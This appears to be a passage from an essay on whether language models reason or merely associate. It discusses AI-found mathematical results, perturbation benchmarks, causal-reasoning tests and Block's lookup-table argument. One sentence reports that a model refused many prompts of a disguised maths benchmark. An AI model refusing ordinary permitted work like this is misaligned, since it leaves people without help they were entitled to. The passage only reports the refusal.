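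In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid can be understood through the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and used advanced number theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics, and has published an abridged version of the model's chain of thought.

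The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length by addition and multiplication alone. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, the map can be undone near every point. The conjecture says that it can then be undone everywhere, so no two points ever land in the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media, which he had found with the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports. Terence Tao writes it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

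(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking the second point by hand takes a minute. At that point 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

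Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The determinant of a map like this could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, and the coefficient of each must be zero. The map's three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total. Tao thought such an example "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. The paper verifies the map in Isabelle, and others published checks in Lean on the day of the announcement. The answer was evidently not common knowledge in the training text. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample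 (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026).

The third result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. Some methods calculate the determinant without working through them all, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of rows. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such method exists for the permanent, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP.

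Anthropic released a proof in November 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that calculating the permanent by addition and multiplication takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for large n, where c is a positive constant. This eventually exceeds any polynomial nᵏ, which equals 2^(k log n), because (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than log n.

Zhang (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, writes that an internal research version of Claude found the proof that VP≠VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. About four hours later, OpenAI published its own proof, with a slightly weaker bound and a formal version. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at important points. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that the Lean versions verify the proofs to a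 much higher standard than journals normally require.

### What these results refute

Nobody had written down a proof of VP ≠ VNP or a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture for a model to repeat. The results therefore refute the claims that language models can only repeat the surface correlations in their training text and that training finds only associative structure. Solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades is perhaps the clearest case of functional structure.

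These results don't show how much of the ability comes from reinforcement learning, so a critic could limit the claim to models trained only to predict text. The results also give little evidence about causal mechanisms, because proving a result about permanents doesn't show that a model can predict what happens when someone pushes a barometer needle.

Models find these proofs by writing out their reasoning, sometimes with tools such as a proof assistant that reports errors. No one has suggested that a model could find them in a single pass. But the same weights produce every token of the chain of thought, so they must contain whatever lets the model choose a useful next step and detect when an approach has failed.

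Perhaps the models only recombined what they had read. The unit distance proof used existing mathematical tools, although applying them to this problem appears to have been new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Jacob Tsimerman, one of the outside mathematicians, said AI systems can try all known methods and keep going longer than people without getting overwhelmed.

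A learner that stored only which things occur together would have had little reason to connect these tools from number theory with a problem about distances in the plane. Number theorists knew the tools well, but OpenAI reports that their relevance to this problem came as a great surprise. Solving a new problem with a known method also requires applying the method correctly. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a similar case. Both end with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book", yet Tom Gur of Cambridge, whom Zhang quotes, thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques.

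The models also fail at most of the open problems people give them. In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, but Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that these were under 10% of the problems the company had tried. The failures don't make the proofs any less correct, but a list of successes alone can't show how often the models succeed.

### When the details change

Researchers test stability by altering problems that a model can already solve. Open problems are useful for testing novelty, but they are a poor test of stability because there is nothing left to discover once someone has solved them.

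In 2023 Wu and colleagues tested language models on what they called counterfactual tasks. GPT-4 was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 but much less accurate in base 9, where the method is the same except that one carries at nine. Asking it to write out its steps often helped, though a gap remained. A year later Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school word problems into templates, called GSM-Symbolic, to vary names and numbers or add an irrelevant clause. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that simple alterations to these problems could reduce accuracy by more than 60%.

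Some of this weakness has gone. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) returned to the GSM-Symbolic problems with changed names and numbers, and found that the model handled the arithmetic reliably with chain of thought alone. Letting the model write a program for each problem made it less robust. If the model misread the problem, the computer carried out the wrong calculation without error, whereas a model reasoning in words could sometimes still reach the right answer.

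Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that variants of harder, olympiad-level problems can still systematically mislead leading models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini-Pro. They are turning 180 such problems into templates, from which they generate the variants. One template gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for a length as a fraction in lowest terms, with the numerator and denominator added together. If BC is 108, CA is 126 and AB is 39, the length is 702/49 and the answer is 751. If the sides are 80, 90 and 20, the length is 1216/161 and the answer is 1377. The same seven steps produce both answers, so a model that follows them should do equally well on either triangle.

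Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues point out that changing the numbers in a problem leaves it unclear whether a wrong answer comes from bad reasoning or bad arithmetic. Their *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) therefore keeps the mathematics the same and disguises the text. It alters problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing every word, weaving two problems together or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. In one version, "Let p be the least prime" becomes "Forbid p be the most antiprime". The prompt always explains how to undo the disguise.

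Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 largely coped with the disguised problems. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts, which lowered its score but doesn't show whether it could have solved them. The five models with downloadable weights did much worse, losing up to 54% of their accuracy on average and up to 100% on some disguises. The researchers counted any answer over 32,000 tokens as wrong, so some of these failures may be due to the length limit. The competition problems were public and the disguises don't change the answers, so a model that recognised a problem could have recalled its answer instead of solving it. The benchmark tests whether a model can cope with strange text, but changing the numbers in the problems would be a better test for memorised answers.

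To separate decoding from reasoning, the researchers also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open-weight models did worse on the last problem when more problems came before it. Golikov and colleagues attribute this to attention spread over the model's own earlier working, and recommend that future systems clear that working between steps.

These failures are evidence of different things. GPT-5 couldn't do some of the simple tasks in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments until it was free to reason, which shows only what it can do in a single pass. The decline in performance when a model is given several problems together disappears when they are asked separately, so the model evidently has a method for the problem but loses track of it in a long text. The failures on the olympiad variants are harder to explain away, because GPT 5.2 can reason at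 length. Lewandowski and colleagues' explanation that nobody has found the right prompt is also less convincing when the model solves the original problem with the same prompt. Reasoning models failed Malek and colleagues' trivialised puzzles too, and those failures are of the same kind. Failures that persist in this way are good evidence that a model relies on a shortcut for that type of problem.

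It would help if researchers could tell a robust answer from a lucky one by looking inside the model. Štefánik and colleagues made this the task of a competition. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether it will also solve variants of that problem. For a model with eight billion weights, predictions from a probe on its activations were right about 58% of the time, and predictions based on its confidence about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error are about eight and ten points, respectively.

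### Questions about causes

Tests of causal reasoning now often follow Pearl's three levels. *METER* (2026) contains 4,145 short texts, each with one multiple-choice question about what caused what, one about the effect of a new event and one about what would have happened if something had been different. Using the same text for all three is sensible because an unfamiliar subject then can't explain why a model does worse on the third question. One example involves a procedure that clears a blocked artery to restore blood flow. A model could answer that from medical knowledge without using the text, which is a reason to include invented causes as well, like the Quabs and Blaongs that Zečević and colleagues used.

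Current models seem to be weakest on counterfactual questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) is about the breakdown of counterfactual reasoning in language models, and *Better Think Thrice* (2026) offers an explanation. It represents a question as a pair (T, Z), where T is 0 for the facts as they were and 1 for a changed premise, and Z is everything else. According to this explanation, training data contain only answers to factual questions, so a model learns the distribution of answers P(Y | T = 0, Z) and has to extrapolate when T is 1.

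This explanation is less convincing than the observation. Training text contains many remarks about what would have happened otherwise, from football reports to accident investigations. And many of the test questions don't have the problem that makes counterfactuals hard in Pearl's theory. Suppose a shop has 12 apples and sells 5, and the question is how many would be left if it had sold 8. Nobody observed that sale, but the question contains all the information needed to get the answer, 4. A model that has learned subtraction as a rule can answer both the factual and the counterfactual version. A model that gets only the factual one right has failed to apply a rule, which reflects what it learned in training rather than a limit on what data can determine.

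Counterfactuals about the world, unlike the apples example, can depend on facts that no record contains. If the records don't show whether a particular patient would have recovered without a drug, a person who has read them can't know either. A fair test would have to separate these two kinds of counterfactual, and give credit for answering that the information is insufficient.

### Could it all be a lookup table?

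Tests of behaviour face an old philosophical objection. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length, all written in advance by a large team. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass any conversational test of that length, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own, because the people who wrote the conversations had done all the thinking.

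Block was right that behaviour alone can't logically exclude such a machine, but the machine's size can. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, prompts of 20 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, which Block's machine wouldn't need to store, so it is fairer to count only tokens that make sense at each position. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each can store 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

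| Sensible tokens at each position | Entries for 20-token prompts | Entries per bit of storage |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | about 10⁹⁴ | about 6 × 10⁸⁰ |
| 100 | 10⁴⁰ | about 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | about 6 million |
| 5 | about 10¹⁴ | about 6 |

People regularly give models prompts of thousands of tokens. With only five sensible choices at each position, a table with an answer for every such prompt wouldn't fit in the model, even if each answer were a single bit. If the entries can be compressed into a short program that regenerates them, the model contains that program rather than the table.

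The mathematical results provide a different argument. The table could contain a proof of VP ≠ VNP only if somebody had already proved it, and nobody had.

A model that answers well across a wide range of prompts can't be storing a whole answer to each one. It may still store many whole answers, including well-known facts and answers to popular test questions. It may also store fragments and combine them, as the heuristic neurons found in models doing arithmetic seem to do. A few thousand reusable fragments take up very little room and can cover an enormous number of prompts, so a model's limited size doesn't rule them out. The tests with changed numbers are a better check on how reliably such fragments cover new cases.

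### Rules in one subject, associations in another

Training adjusts one set of weights to do well on many kinds of text, and it need not produce the same kind of solution for all of them. A model has to store the capital of Australia because no rule will produce it. Sums follow a rule, and in Nanda and colleagues' small network the general method also needed smaller weights than memorising the answers. Some subjects fall between these two, with a shortcut that is right nearly every time, and training may stop at that shortcut, as it did when BERT counted the rules in a logic puzzle. Developers can also reward correct proofs and working programs automatically, but advice about a marriage is much harder to score.

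One model can therefore have functional structure in one subject and associative structure in another. Claude's answer to Cook is a small example. When Claude said that the Jacobian conjecture was open, it was repeating its training text, although a closely related model had just found the counterexample. A model can do little else when the facts have changed since training and it can't look them up.

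Both sides of the dispute tend to generalise too far from their favourite cases. The VP ≠ VNP proof doesn't show that the same model would predict the side effects of a new drug, or even that it would ignore the five small kiwis. Nor does subtracting the kiwis show that a model can't prove theorems, let alone that other models can't. Golikov and colleagues gave the same disguised problems to eight models, all of them transformers trained on text. Some lost almost no accuracy while others lost half, so a conclusion about language models in general drawn from any one of the eight would have been wrong about several of the others.
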